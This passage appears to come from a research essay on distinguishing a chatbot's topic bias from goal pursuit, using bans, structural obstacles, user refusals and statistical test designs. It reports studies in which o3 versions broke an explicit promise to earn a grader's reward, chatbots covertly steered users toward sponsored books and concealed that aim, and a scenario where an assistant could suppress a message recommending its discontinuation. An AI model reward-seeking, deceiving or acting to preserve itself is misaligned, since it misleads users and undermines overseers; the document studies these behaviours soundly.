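Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and found a much larger effect. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the system that grades the model rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

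A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents discussed honesty and finishing the task, but they differed in who preferred each. A bias towards either subject would therefore affect both copies of the model about equally, so it can't easily explain a gap of 78 percentage points. The late version's behaviour depended on what it believed would earn a high grade.

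The content of the documents also had an effect. Both sets made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before the fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty had made honesty more salient to the model, regardless of who was supposed to prefer it. Testing only one set would have mixed this effect with that of the grader's preference.

Penalising one rewarded behaviour during training can also lead to another taking its place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised long answers while training a small Llama model, and its answers became shorter but more overconfident. Overconfidence isn't close in meaning to length, but it was another way to score well. Training produced this substitute, so the result doesn't show that a finished model would look for one.

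### When the ban itself brings up the topic

An instruction not to talk about goblins puts goblins into the prompt, and this alone can make them more likely. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that language models give higher probabilities to words that have appeared in the prompt, even when the researchers chose those words at random. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) states the effect as a difference in log-probability. For a word *w*, added text *c* and a question *q*,

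log *p*(*w* | *c*, *q*) − log *p*(*w* | *q*)

is positive on average if *w* appears in *c*. When the added text is a ban, this effect works against the meaning of the instruction. A chatbot might then mention goblins after a ban because of the ban, with no earlier bias and no goal.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* measured how often a ban makes the banned word more likely in the small Qwen model by comparing the probability of the obvious answer with and without the instruction not to use it. The model's most likely answer broke the ban on 624 questions. The instruction had raised the word's probability in 27.2% of these failures, and in another 39.9% it had lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough. It had also raised the probability in 12.8% of the 1,876 questions on which the model obeyed. Priming by the ban is therefore real, but it accounts for a minority of failures.

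The comparison with successes matters because it showed that another supposed sign of priming was useless. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of the failures, but also in 92.6% of the successes. Someone who looked only at the failures might have blamed priming for nearly all of them. The first version of the study had no such comparison, and its author reran all the experiments after finding this and other errors.

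Stray mentions of goblins most resemble the cases where the forbidden word was already improbable before the ban. In the 1,004 questions where its probability started below 0.2, the ban lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures. The average across all these questions hardly changed. Some of the rise in the failures follows from how failure is defined, since a word has to be fairly probable to become the model's answer. Requiring one-word answers may also exaggerate the effect, because a word in the instruction is then an obvious candidate.

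A developer should therefore measure the probability of the topic with and without the ban, in both the suspect model and one without the habit. If the ban makes an unaltered model start mentioning goblins, similar mentions by the suspect chatbot are weak evidence of anything. The study also suggests bans that don't name the word, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of banning "Paris", but it didn't test them. An instruction that bans a whole subject still has to indicate that subject, and in the white bear study even a description of the forbidden concept left a trace of it inside the model. A judge that silently rejects replies avoids this problem because it adds nothing to the prompt.

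### Moral concerns in strategic language

Jalal-Kamali also tested a ban on a whole subject. He gave six leading models 100 requests for advice on mildly questionable matters, with and without an instruction to leave out moral considerations. In one example, a user who has missed a deadline that affects the whole team asks for a practical plan for self-protection, with no discussion of ethics or honesty. The models then judged one another's replies. One label was for moral concerns expressed in strategic language, such as recommending honesty because it reduces risk.

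The models used this disguise less often once the instruction had blocked open moral advice, whereas one would expect them to use it more if they had been pursuing a moral influence on users. Between 17 and 68 of each model's 100 replies were labeled as using it without the instruction, and between 2 and 13 with it. Llama is the clearest example. Without the instruction, it replaced the requested tactics with moral advice in 77 replies and used strategic language for moral concerns in 17. With the instruction, these numbers fell to 0 and 13, and 82 replies contained no moral considerations.

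Some disguised concerns remained, as we would expect from a weakened bias, but the label is not very reliable. The judges agreed only moderately on separating disguised concerns from a brief moral aside or from none (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). What looks like a disguised concern may also just be good practical advice, such as telling someone to be honest with their manager because the manager will find out anyway.

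Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 did resist the instruction, but they mostly did so openly. Opus objected to the instruction but still gave the advice in 17 replies, and GPT-5 refused to give the requested tactics in 16.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six whose responses included its reasoning. It mentioned the excluded concern in 83 of 100 cases and set it aside every time without objecting. These mentions don't necessarily show that the model still cares about the subject and is holding back, because the instruction had already raised the subject, and the count includes cases where the model mentioned ethics only to note that the user didn't want to hear about it.

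## Do structural obstacles tell them apart?

A structural obstacle is part of the task itself, not a rule against words or subjects. Some structural obstacles leave the chatbot no room to mention the topic. Others let it mention the topic only after it has done something unrelated, and these are much better for distinguishing a bias from a goal.

### No room for the topic

A developer can prevent a chatbot from mentioning goblins by restricting its answers to "yes" or "no", or to fixed options on a form. In the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, for example, every answer from GPT-OSS-20B had to name one of four directions. A model with an overwhelming bias towards goblins and a model pursuing the topic would both name a direction, and both should start mentioning goblins again when ordinary conversation resumes. This pattern of mentions stopping and then returning therefore has a likelihood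 ratio close to 1.

The chatbot's behavior after the obstacle is removed might help a little to distinguish pursuit from bias. A chatbot pursuing a certain amount of goblin talk could compensate by mentioning goblins more often than before. A chatbot with only a bias should return to its old rate, or a slightly lower one, because each mention of such a creature makes another more likely and the form contains none.

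The effect of a strict length limit is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a model with a concept-level prior had five places where it could mention a creature, and it mentioned one at least once in 85% of replies. If the limit left only one place, that share would fall to 31%. A chatbot pursuing the topic might use that place for a goblin, but it might also drop goblins first to save room for the user's answer.

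### A step unrelated to the topic

Suppose the chatbot can get to goblins only by first asking for the user's time zone. Time zones are not close in meaning to goblins, so a concept-level prior doesn't favour the question. A biased chatbot should ask it equally often whether or not it leads to goblins, whereas a chatbot pursuing the topic should ask it more often when it does. As before, the test contrasts closeness with usefulness, but here the rules of the task determine what is useful, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it from users' reactions.

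The prediction fits the definition of agents in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper gives the example of a mouse on ice with a square on either side, one of which holds cheese. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse has a 70% chance of getting it by choosing right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and a 30% chance by choosing left. If the cheese were on the left 90% of the time instead, these figures would swap, and a mouse that knew this should change direction. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it perfectly but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

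For the test to work, the mouse has to know that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are not agents in this sense once training ends, because their policies are fixed and can't adapt when the effects of their actions change. A chatbot's weights are usually fixed too, but a developer can describe the change in the prompt, and the test then depends on the chatbot understanding the description.

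Infants seem to treat a detour differently when something makes it necessary. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed infants an animated red block going round a wall to reach an object, then added a second object. The infants looked longer on average when the block went to the new object (10.8 seconds) than when it went to the old one (7.4 seconds), which suggests they expected it to keep its goal. Infants who had seen the block take the same roundabout path with no wall in the way showed no reliable difference (5.1 and 6.0 seconds). Each group had only 16 infants, but the same comparison is right for chatbots because it keeps the behaviour the same and changes only whether there is a reason for it.

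### A key with and without a door

Arghal and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a language model in their grid study. GPT-OSS-20B always fetched the key when a locked door made it necessary, but fetched it in only 17% of runs without the door. A bias towards keys would not by itself explain that drop, because the key was there in both cases and only its usefulness had changed.

While the door was there, 98.7% of the model's moves were on a shortest route. Fetching the key was part of that route, so nobody could tell from those runs that the model was also drawn to the key itself. This showed only once the key was useless, when 75% of the model's wasted moves went towards it. The model wasted these moves even though it had been told to take as few steps as possible. Wasted moves towards the key were still only roughly 2% of the total, because the model made the best move 97.2% of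 the time.

The model's attraction to the useless key was easier to see when collecting it didn't lengthen the route. On the grid with two equally short paths, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. A chatbot could likewise ask a question partly because it leads to goblins and partly out of habit, and a developer would see the habit only by making the question useless for reaching that topic.

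Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and told the model to get the key first if a door blocked its path. The 100% figure is less impressive as a result, because the model could follow that rule without working out for itself what the key was for.

Neither the 75% nor the 67.3% has a baseline. If the key lay along the main side passage, most wrong turns would have led towards it anyway, so the 75% should be compared with results from the same grid without a key. The researchers did run the two-path grid without its key, but reported only the model's success and accuracy, not how often it chose the path where the key had been. If the model already preferred that path, the key had less effect than one would infer from the 67.3%.

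In an older experiment, an agent was more strongly attracted to keys. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes mazes in which the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that focused on collecting keys did well. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tried to collect as many keys as possible and only sometimes visited chests.

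The mix of keys and chests determines whether a maze can reveal what an agent values. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish an agent that values keys from one that values only chests, because both will collect the keys and open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that values keys usually makes long detours for keys it can't use. A chatbot test needs something like these surplus keys, namely questions whose answers have no further use.

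Developmental psychologists face the same problem. Eight-month-old infants pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach, which looks like choosing a means to an end. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* raises the possibility that the infants pull cloths out of automatic habit, and that the toy catches their attention when it moves.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Rhyming verse also requires preparation, because a line can end sensibly in "rabbit" only if the words before it fit. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit" at the line break, the words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme word. One result, quoted by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) in *What's the plan?*, was "His hunger was a powerful habit".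 When the researchers added the pattern for "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although it no longer rhymed.

This is better evidence of planning than a synonym is. When "gremlin" replaces a banned "goblin", everything before the blocked word can stay the same. In the couplet, earlier words changed too, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". "Like" comes three words before "rabbit" and is unrelated to it in meaning, so a bias towards rabbits might favour "burrow" or "hop" but would not favour "like". The model wrote "like" partly because it led towards "rabbit", much as a chatbot might ask about time zones because the question leads towards its topic.

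However, the researchers changed the planned end word and left the model free to use any words leading up to it. The model then wrote a line ending in "habit" instead of "rabbit". To test whether it would find another way to reach "rabbit", they would have had to leave the "rabbit" pattern alone, ban "like", and see whether the line still ended in "rabbit".

It is also unclear how often models plan this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which that representation also shapes the words leading up to it. Of the two, backward planning resembles taking a preparatory step. The paper reports a simple case in Qwen3-14B, which completed "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represented "accountant".

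Researchers found little backward planning in couplets. When they altered the patterns for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

Maar and colleagues report more planning, in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and had the model supply a new ending without seeing the first line. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the line must have made it more likely. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, since a line can make its own rhyme slightly more likely even if changing the planned rhyme doesn't produce a better-prepared line.

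In some small models, an added word can behave just like a bias. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, studied four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests, he strengthened the pattern for a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line. The word came out as the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later was unaffected. The method may partly explain this, because Jacopin selected patterns that directly promote a particular word and could have missed any that represent a plan. He thinks the result limits where Anthropic's finding applies but does not refute it.

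Even clear planning within a line doesn't show that a model has a goal that lasts across a conversation. The request for a couplet gives the model a reason to look for a rhyme such as "rabbit", the model writes every word leading up to it, and the plan is complete when the line ends. A chatbot steering a user towards goblins would have to ask a question, wait for an answer it doesn't control, and then return to the same aim in its next reply. Something in the conversation so far or in its weights would have to produce that aim each time.

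### The same question with and without a purpose

For a conversational test, a developer needs a neutral question that leads to goblins in one condition and not in the other. Suppose a support chatbot fills in a form with fixed options, so that it has no other room for goblins. Before it files the form, it may ask the user about their time zone or their browser, or ask nothing. The question it asks determines what kind of code name it can then give the fault:

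| Chatbot's question | Test condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Time zone | a creature from folklore | a metal |
| Browser | a metal | a creature from folklore |
| None | a number | a number |

The developer counts how often the chatbot asks about the time zone. The instructions in the two conditions use the same words and differ only in which question goes with which kind of name. A chatbot with a concept-level prior may well choose "goblin" once it has a list of creatures, but it should ask about time zones equally often in both conditions. A chatbot pursuing goblins should ask more often in the test condition. Training is unlikely to have rewarded this question for leading to creatures, because the developer has just invented the rule.

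The design doesn't fully separate closeness from usefulness. In the test condition, "time zone" appears next to "creature from folklore", and a strong bias might favour a phrase just because it is near the topic in the prompt. Running the test on a comparison model with a known concept-level prior would show the size of this effect.

The developer should also include a model instructed to get creature names onto the forms. If even this model asks about time zones equally often in both conditions, it has probably not understood the rules, and the same result from the suspect chatbot would mean little. Arghal and colleagues had this problem with grids where the model could not see every square. GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both kept retracing their steps and heading for known dead ends, so the researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the skill or the goal. They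 left those grids out of the main study.

To test whether an aim lasts, the developer could put several unrelated exchanges between the question and the choice of a code name. If the difference remained after the delay, it would be evidence of planning over more than one reply, which the rhyme experiments can't provide.

### How many conversations?

Suppose the chatbot really asks about the time zone in 30% of conversations in the test condition and 20% in the control condition. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of conversations needed in each condition is then about

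*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)²

= 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

or 580 in total. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The next bracket measures how much the two counts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference in rates. With only 50 conversations in each condition, the developer would detect the difference about one time in five. If the true rates were 25% and 20%, each condition would need about 1,090 conversations.

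If the rates are 30% and 20%, the expected numbers of time-zone questions in 290 conversations per condition are 87 and 58. Those exact counts would be about 49 times as probable under these rates as they would be if both rates were 25%. That is far stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.1 from a single return after a word ban. The ratio of 49 somewhat overstates the evidence for pursuit, because it assumes that the developer predicted both rates correctly in advance. The result wouldn't show why the chatbot wanted creature names. It might be pursuing goblins as a topic, or it might expect users to find the names funny.

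A real difference could be small, judging by the closest existing experiment. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models in 11 simulated settings where the models could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings, including whether the misbehaviour would achieve its intended outcome.

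That feature had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences drove the misbehaviour less strongly than more conspicuous parts of the story did. But they don't know whether the models understood when an action would work, which was often less obvious in their settings than a threat or a conflict of goals. The developer should therefore state the time-zone test's rule plainly and check in separate conversations that the chatbot can say which question leads to which names.

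The result can be reported as an odds ratio, as in their study, instead of a difference in percentages, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. In the time-zone example, the odds are 0.30/0.70 in the test condition and 0.20/0.80 in the control condition, so the odds ratio is about 1.7.

They also warn against adjusting a scenario until the behaviour appears and then comparing it with a version that lacks the suspected cause. Some of the behaviour in the adjusted scenario will be due to luck or to details of its wording, so the rate will tend to fall in the other version even if the suspected cause has no effect. If the chatbot hardly ever asks about time zones at first, the developer should use conversations from both conditions to revise the wording they share, then restart the count with new conversations.

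## What does it show when a chatbot returns to a topic the user has refused?

A user refusal differs from the other obstacles because it comes from the person the chatbot is talking to, who either says they don't want the topic or changes the subject. At least three behaviors can then make the chatbot seem to be insisting on the topic. It may repeat what it did before, change tactics to suit the reason the user gave, or drop the topic and return to it once the conversation has moved on.

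### Repeating, adapting and returning

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to stop mentioning goblins because they frighten her, and its next reply blames a goblin for another software fault. A concept-level prior would produce this repetition, since the bias still acts on every word. A chatbot pursuing the topic might also repeat itself, but it should try something else after repeated failures.

A chatbot adapting to a user's fear of goblins would address the fear, perhaps by mentioning that the goblins in some old stories do the housework. If she had said that goblins bored her, it would do better to offer a surprising fact. If she were in a hurry, it might promise to keep it to one line. A bias towards goblins doesn't make the chatbot more likely to choose whichever of these replies would best win over a particular user.

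*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models tailor persuasion to a person, includes an example of a model adapting to an objection. The model was assigned to change a simulated client's view. When the client objected that protests block traffic and bother friends, the model stopped arguing from abstract principles and described the practical effects of protest.

Both a bias and pursuit predict that a chatbot will return to a refused topic. A chatbot biased toward goblins mentions them again when they next fit the text, and one pursuing the topic may have been waiting for a better moment.

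| After the refusal, the chatbot | Word-level prior | Concept-level prior | Adaptive pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the same move | likely, with the same word | likely, in varying words | possible, but less likely the more often it fails |
| changes tactics to fit the reason given | no more often than chance | little more often than chance | likely, if the user gives a reason |
| returns after a change of subject | likely, with the same word | likely, in any wording | likely, perhaps at a better moment |

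Returning to a refused topic is clear evidence of pursuit only if the chatbot changes tactics in a way that fits the particular refusal. A change alone isn't enough, because a bias toward a concept already produces varied wording. Even a change that fits the refusal needs to be checked against a biased comparison model. If the refusal contains the word "frighten", for example, any reply is more likely to include reassuring language, and a biased model could combine that language with its usual goblins.

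### Declined referrals to outside help

The most thorough test of what chatbots do after a refusal is in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what happens when a user discloses suicidal thoughts and then declines the chatbot's recommendation to seek outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. Chatbots are supposed to recommend such help, and since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who disclose suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

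The researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with a disclosure at one of three levels of severity. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, and kept declining if the chatbot repeated the recommendation, up to ten times. The user then asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, regardless of what the chatbot replied.

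Every conversation included a referral, nearly always in the first reply, but the chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent, was still doing so after an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, the least persistent. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending help after the tenth refusal.

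The most persistent chatbots mostly repeated the recommendation. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. A person trying to change someone's mind would often start with that question. *Don't Take No For An Answer* describes experiments by Boster and colleagues on this technique, in which the requester responds to a refusal by asking "Why not?" and then tries to deal with the objection.

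All 1,491 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's non-empty replies after a refusal were unique, so it wasn't returning a fixed safety message. But this variety isn't adaptation, because a model that picks its words at random will rarely write the same paragraph twice. Some chatbots' replies came closer to adapting by guessing what was stopping the user and addressing it, for instance by pointing out that a service was free and confidential. That may help some people, but it doesn't respond to a reason the user has given.

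The script gave the chatbots little to adapt to. Most of the ten refusals only restated that the user didn't want to talk to anyone else. A few included a reason, for example that talking to someone else wouldn't fix the problem or that nobody would understand. The refusals came in the same order every time, so if a chatbot changed its approach at the fifth one, the cause could have been either the new reason or the number of refusals so far.

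Nepal and colleagues didn't design their study to detect goals, and the chatbot's persistence in it is intended and protective. They think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but they also criticize repeating it without trying to understand the refusal. Their results show that a chatbot can keep returning to a subject through ten refusals with hardly any sign of adapting, but not that it would still fail to adapt if it had better information about the user's reasons.

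### Dropping the subject and coming back

After the user asked to change the subject, the chatbot recommended outside help again in 53.6% of conversations. Among the chatbots that gave up early, persistence before the change was a poor guide to whether they would recommend help again afterward. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, yet did so again after the change of subject in 76.0% of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro also tended to give up early, but it repeated the recommendation after the change in only 1.3%.

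A modest, steady tendency to give referrals could produce the figure for Opus 5.5, even though it looks like patience. This phase of the conversation contained 11 replies, one to the request for a new subject and ten to the lines about history. If each had an independent 12% chance of containing a referral, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.88¹¹, or about 76%. The real replies weren't independent, and the judge counted even a passing reminder that a crisis line was available, so a chatbot that mentioned the crisis line once more while agreeing to change the subject would count as having returned to the refused topic.

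Chatbots renewed the referral in 40.0% of conversations that began with a passive wish to be dead, but in 68.4% of those that began with an intention to act. An aim of keeping the user safe would explain this difference. Training the models to mention help more often when the risk is greater would also explain it, even without any estimate of whether another mention would work. The more alarming disclosure also remained in the text throughout the conversation, so it may have kept prompting the referral.

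### Systems told to persuade

Systems with an assigned goal give a better idea of what adaptation looks like. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an eBook using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Software randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored, but most participants were not told this. People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

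With the search page, which put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally, slightly more did (26.8%). When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. It was 40.7% when they also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a liking for particular books or genres can't explain these results. The chatbots told to persuade praised whichever books were sponsored, and they tailored their descriptions of those books to the customer far more often than their descriptions of other books. They also gave more warnings about the unsponsored books. The chatbot without this instruction described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same language. So what the persuading chatbots wrote about a book depended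 on whether recommending it served their assigned goal.

The chatbots also changed their methods when the researchers told them to hide their purpose. Before that instruction, they tailored descriptions to the customer 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, and this gap fell to 33 points. They had given other books perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often than sponsored ones, and that gap fell to 8 points. They kept promoting the sponsored books, but less conspicuously. However, they were adapting to the researchers' instruction, not to a customer's refusal. Refusal tests may also miss a chatbot that hides its aim, because the user may see very little persistence.

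*SmartSalesBench* (Teja, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does include refusals. It told small models to sell Samsung phones to 12 kinds of simulated buyer, each with a different reason to resist, such as price, privacy, electronic waste or loyalty to Apple. An argument about recycling should work on the buyer worried about waste but not on the one worried about privacy, so the setup seems well suited to testing whether a seller adapts.

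But the sellers' prompts also set out a schedule, which was to find out what the buyer needed, pitch, answer objections and then make a final offer. A seller could therefore change tactics halfway through because of the schedule rather than anything the buyer had said. There is little sign that the fit between seller and buyer mattered much. Four of the five sellers, despite quite different styles, sold the Apple loyalist a phone in 50.1% to 51.8% of conversations. All five did worst with a business owner worried about downtime, at 16.8% to 21.7%.

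Those figures should be read with caution. The counts listed for ten of the 60 seller-buyer pairings add up to 6,864, just over half of the benchmark's 13,680 conversations, although an even split would give each pairing only 228. Llama 3.1 8B's standard run also has two scores for how well buyers stayed in character, 6.82 in one table and 7.53 in another.

The benchmark also can't show whether selling for longer works. Llama 3.1 8B made a sale in 24.2% of conversations with a limit of ten turns and 22.9% with a limit of 20. The average conversation lasted a little over eight turns under both limits, so few can have used many of the extra turns.

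A system trained to persuade, as opposed to one merely told to, shows something closer to adaptation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model against simulated people with one of four hidden kinds of resistance:

- a firm belief, which takes evidence to shift;
- a view tied to the person's identity, which they need a face-saving way to change;
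- a dislike of pressure, which calls for leaving the choice to them;
- mixed feelings, which the person needs help to sort out.

The simulated people also became permanently resistant to any tactic the model used more than twice without progress. After training, the model asked an open question about the person's concerns in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best of five models that had instructions but no such training.

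Asking a question and then proposing a plan would help a persuader fit its argument to the person's answer, but a model might also have learned to do this as a routine, whatever the person said. To tell which, one would have to compare the arguments the model used against each of the four kinds of resistance. Liu and colleagues show the pattern by counting how often the model used each move at each turn, and those counts can't distinguish the two explanations.

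Models also use persuasive language without being asked, and then it varies little with the user's response. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated conversations between five models and users who replied in 15 different styles, including arguing, correcting the model and venting. Nearly every model reply contained some persuasive technique, most often an appeal to logic. The mix of techniques changed with the subject, with much more encouragement in conversations about mental health. It stayed largely the same across the users' styles, though emotional messages brought somewhat more support and encouragement. This looks more like a writing habit than an attempt to overcome each user's resistance, but the study did not examine specific reasons for refusing.

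### Why a refused topic can return without a goal

Saying "no more goblins" mentions goblins, which can make the topic more likely to come up again, as can a ban that names its subject. Everything said before the refusal also stays in the conversation, and the model processes it again before each reply.

In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rejected content can return even when there is no reason to suspect the model of pursuing it. In one task, the model had to work out the cost of four bags. The user suggested buying two instead, then decided against it, so the right answer was still the cost of four. Across 414 tasks, eight models averaged 55.4% correct when the user made no such suggestion and 47.4% when the user made one and withdrew it. They averaged 51.0% when that exchange was replaced by an equally long one that only clarified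 the task, so the extra conversation accounts for about half of the drop.

The researchers then looked at tasks that a model had solved without the suggestion but got wrong after the user withdrew it. In 59.6% of these errors, the answer contained the rejected content. More rejections lowered accuracy further. In four models, it fell by 20.8 percentage points after four rejected suggestions, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of clarification. A user who keeps telling a chatbot to drop a topic may similarly make it more likely to return to that topic.

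A chatbot may also return to a refused topic because it fails to detect that the subject has changed. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked models which earlier messages were relevant to the latest one. At the join, the correct answer was none. In conversations of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B selected at least one earlier message in 88% of these cases and OpenAI's o3 in under 1%. In casual chat, o3's figure was 31%. These are older models, and selecting a message as relevant isn't the same as bringing up its topic. Still, a model that treats old material as relevant could return to it without pursuing a goal.

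Developers may also want a chatbot to persist on safety topics, which complicates the interpretation. A rule to mention a crisis line whenever a user seems at risk would make a chatbot repeat the mention and return to it later, even if the model had no estimate of what the mention would achieve. Nepal and colleagues compared two versions of the same chatbot in five cases, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five. The simulated users followed the same script with both versions, so something about the models or their training had changed. Persistence on a safety topic is therefore poor evidence about why a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins.

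Stopping is ambiguous too, since an obedient model will stop regardless of its bias or goal. In the referral study, the chatbots that gave up sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). A chatbot might do this to keep the user talking, but it might also be going along with the scripted user, whose opening refusal said that they would rather keep talking to the chatbot.

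### Controls for a refusal test

A developer can test how much of a return comes from the refusal's wording by copying a conversation up to the refusal and continuing it in three ways. In one copy, the user says "no more goblins", and in another only "let's leave that". In the third, the user asks an unrelated question of similar length, like the clarifications that Chen and colleagues used. If the chatbot returns to goblins much more often after the refusal that names them than after the one that doesn't, the name is probably part of the cause.

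In another copy of the conversation, the user refuses a different topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot compares bugs to both goblins and football, and that goblins appear in 30% of its later replies when the user refuses nothing, 18% when the user refuses goblins, and 20% when the user refuses only football. Most of the drop after the user refuses goblins then comes from a general restraint after any complaint. The developer should also check whether football comes back after the user has refused it. If the chatbot returns to every refused topic, it probably has trouble dropping topics in general, and its return to goblins is weak evidence of a particular pull toward them.

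The most informative control is to vary the user's reason for refusing. The four kinds of resistance in Liu and colleagues' simulation would be a good starting point, because each calls for a different response. The developer gives each reason equally often, in random order, and someone who can't see the reason classifies the tactic in the chatbot's next attempt. A chatbot that ignores the reason will use the tactic that suits it a quarter of the time, even if it strongly prefers one. If it always offers evidence, for example, its tactic will suit only the users who need evidence.

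The chatbot should be compared with a model known to have a concept-level prior. That model's tactic may fit the user's reason for refusing more than a quarter of the time, just because the reason influences its wording. Suppose the chatbot returns to the topic in 40 conversations and its tactic fits the reason in 20 of them. This result is about 315 times as probable for a chatbot that matches half the time as for one that ignores the reason and matches a quarter of the time ((0.5/0.25)²⁰ × (0.5/0.75)²⁰). If the model with the prior matches 35% of the time, the ratio against that model is only about 7.

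Some of the user's reasons for refusing should be ones that no argument can remove. *Overcoming expressed obstacles to compliance* reports that people who read others well and adapt easily were more likely to keep trying to persuade someone who was unwilling than someone who was unable. Similarly, a chatbot pursuing the topic of goblins might argue with a user who finds them silly but wait if the user has to leave for a meeting. A bias alone gives no reason to expect this difference, except where the wording of the refusal affects the chatbot's reply.

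Finally, the developer can start a fresh conversation with no memory of the old one. If goblins come up as often as they did before the refusal, the habit must come from the model or its standing instructions rather than from the earlier conversation. It could still be either a bias or a goal. If goblins appear only in the original conversation, the text of that conversation is a likelier cause than a lasting tendency to raise the topic. The developer has to make sure that memory is off, because a stored note that the user dislikes goblins would put the word back into the prompt.

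## Does changing what the topic is worth tell more than blocking it?

Bans, judges and refusals are obstacles to raising the topic, but they don't change what the chatbot gains by raising it. A developer can instead change that gain without adding an obstacle. Psychologists do this with animals to separate goal-directed actions, which depend on their expected results, from habits, which a familiar situation triggers regardless of the result.

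### Two tests from animal learning

*Outcome devaluation* makes a reward less desirable and checks whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it is full, or gives it a drug that makes it feel sick after eating them, and returns it to the lever. Rats press less for the unwanted food after moderate training, but keep pressing after very long training.

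No pellets arrive during the test. If they did, even a habit might fade, because the rat could learn from the unwanted pellets to stop pressing. Without them, the rat can adjust only by combining its existing knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its existing sense of what pellets are now worth.

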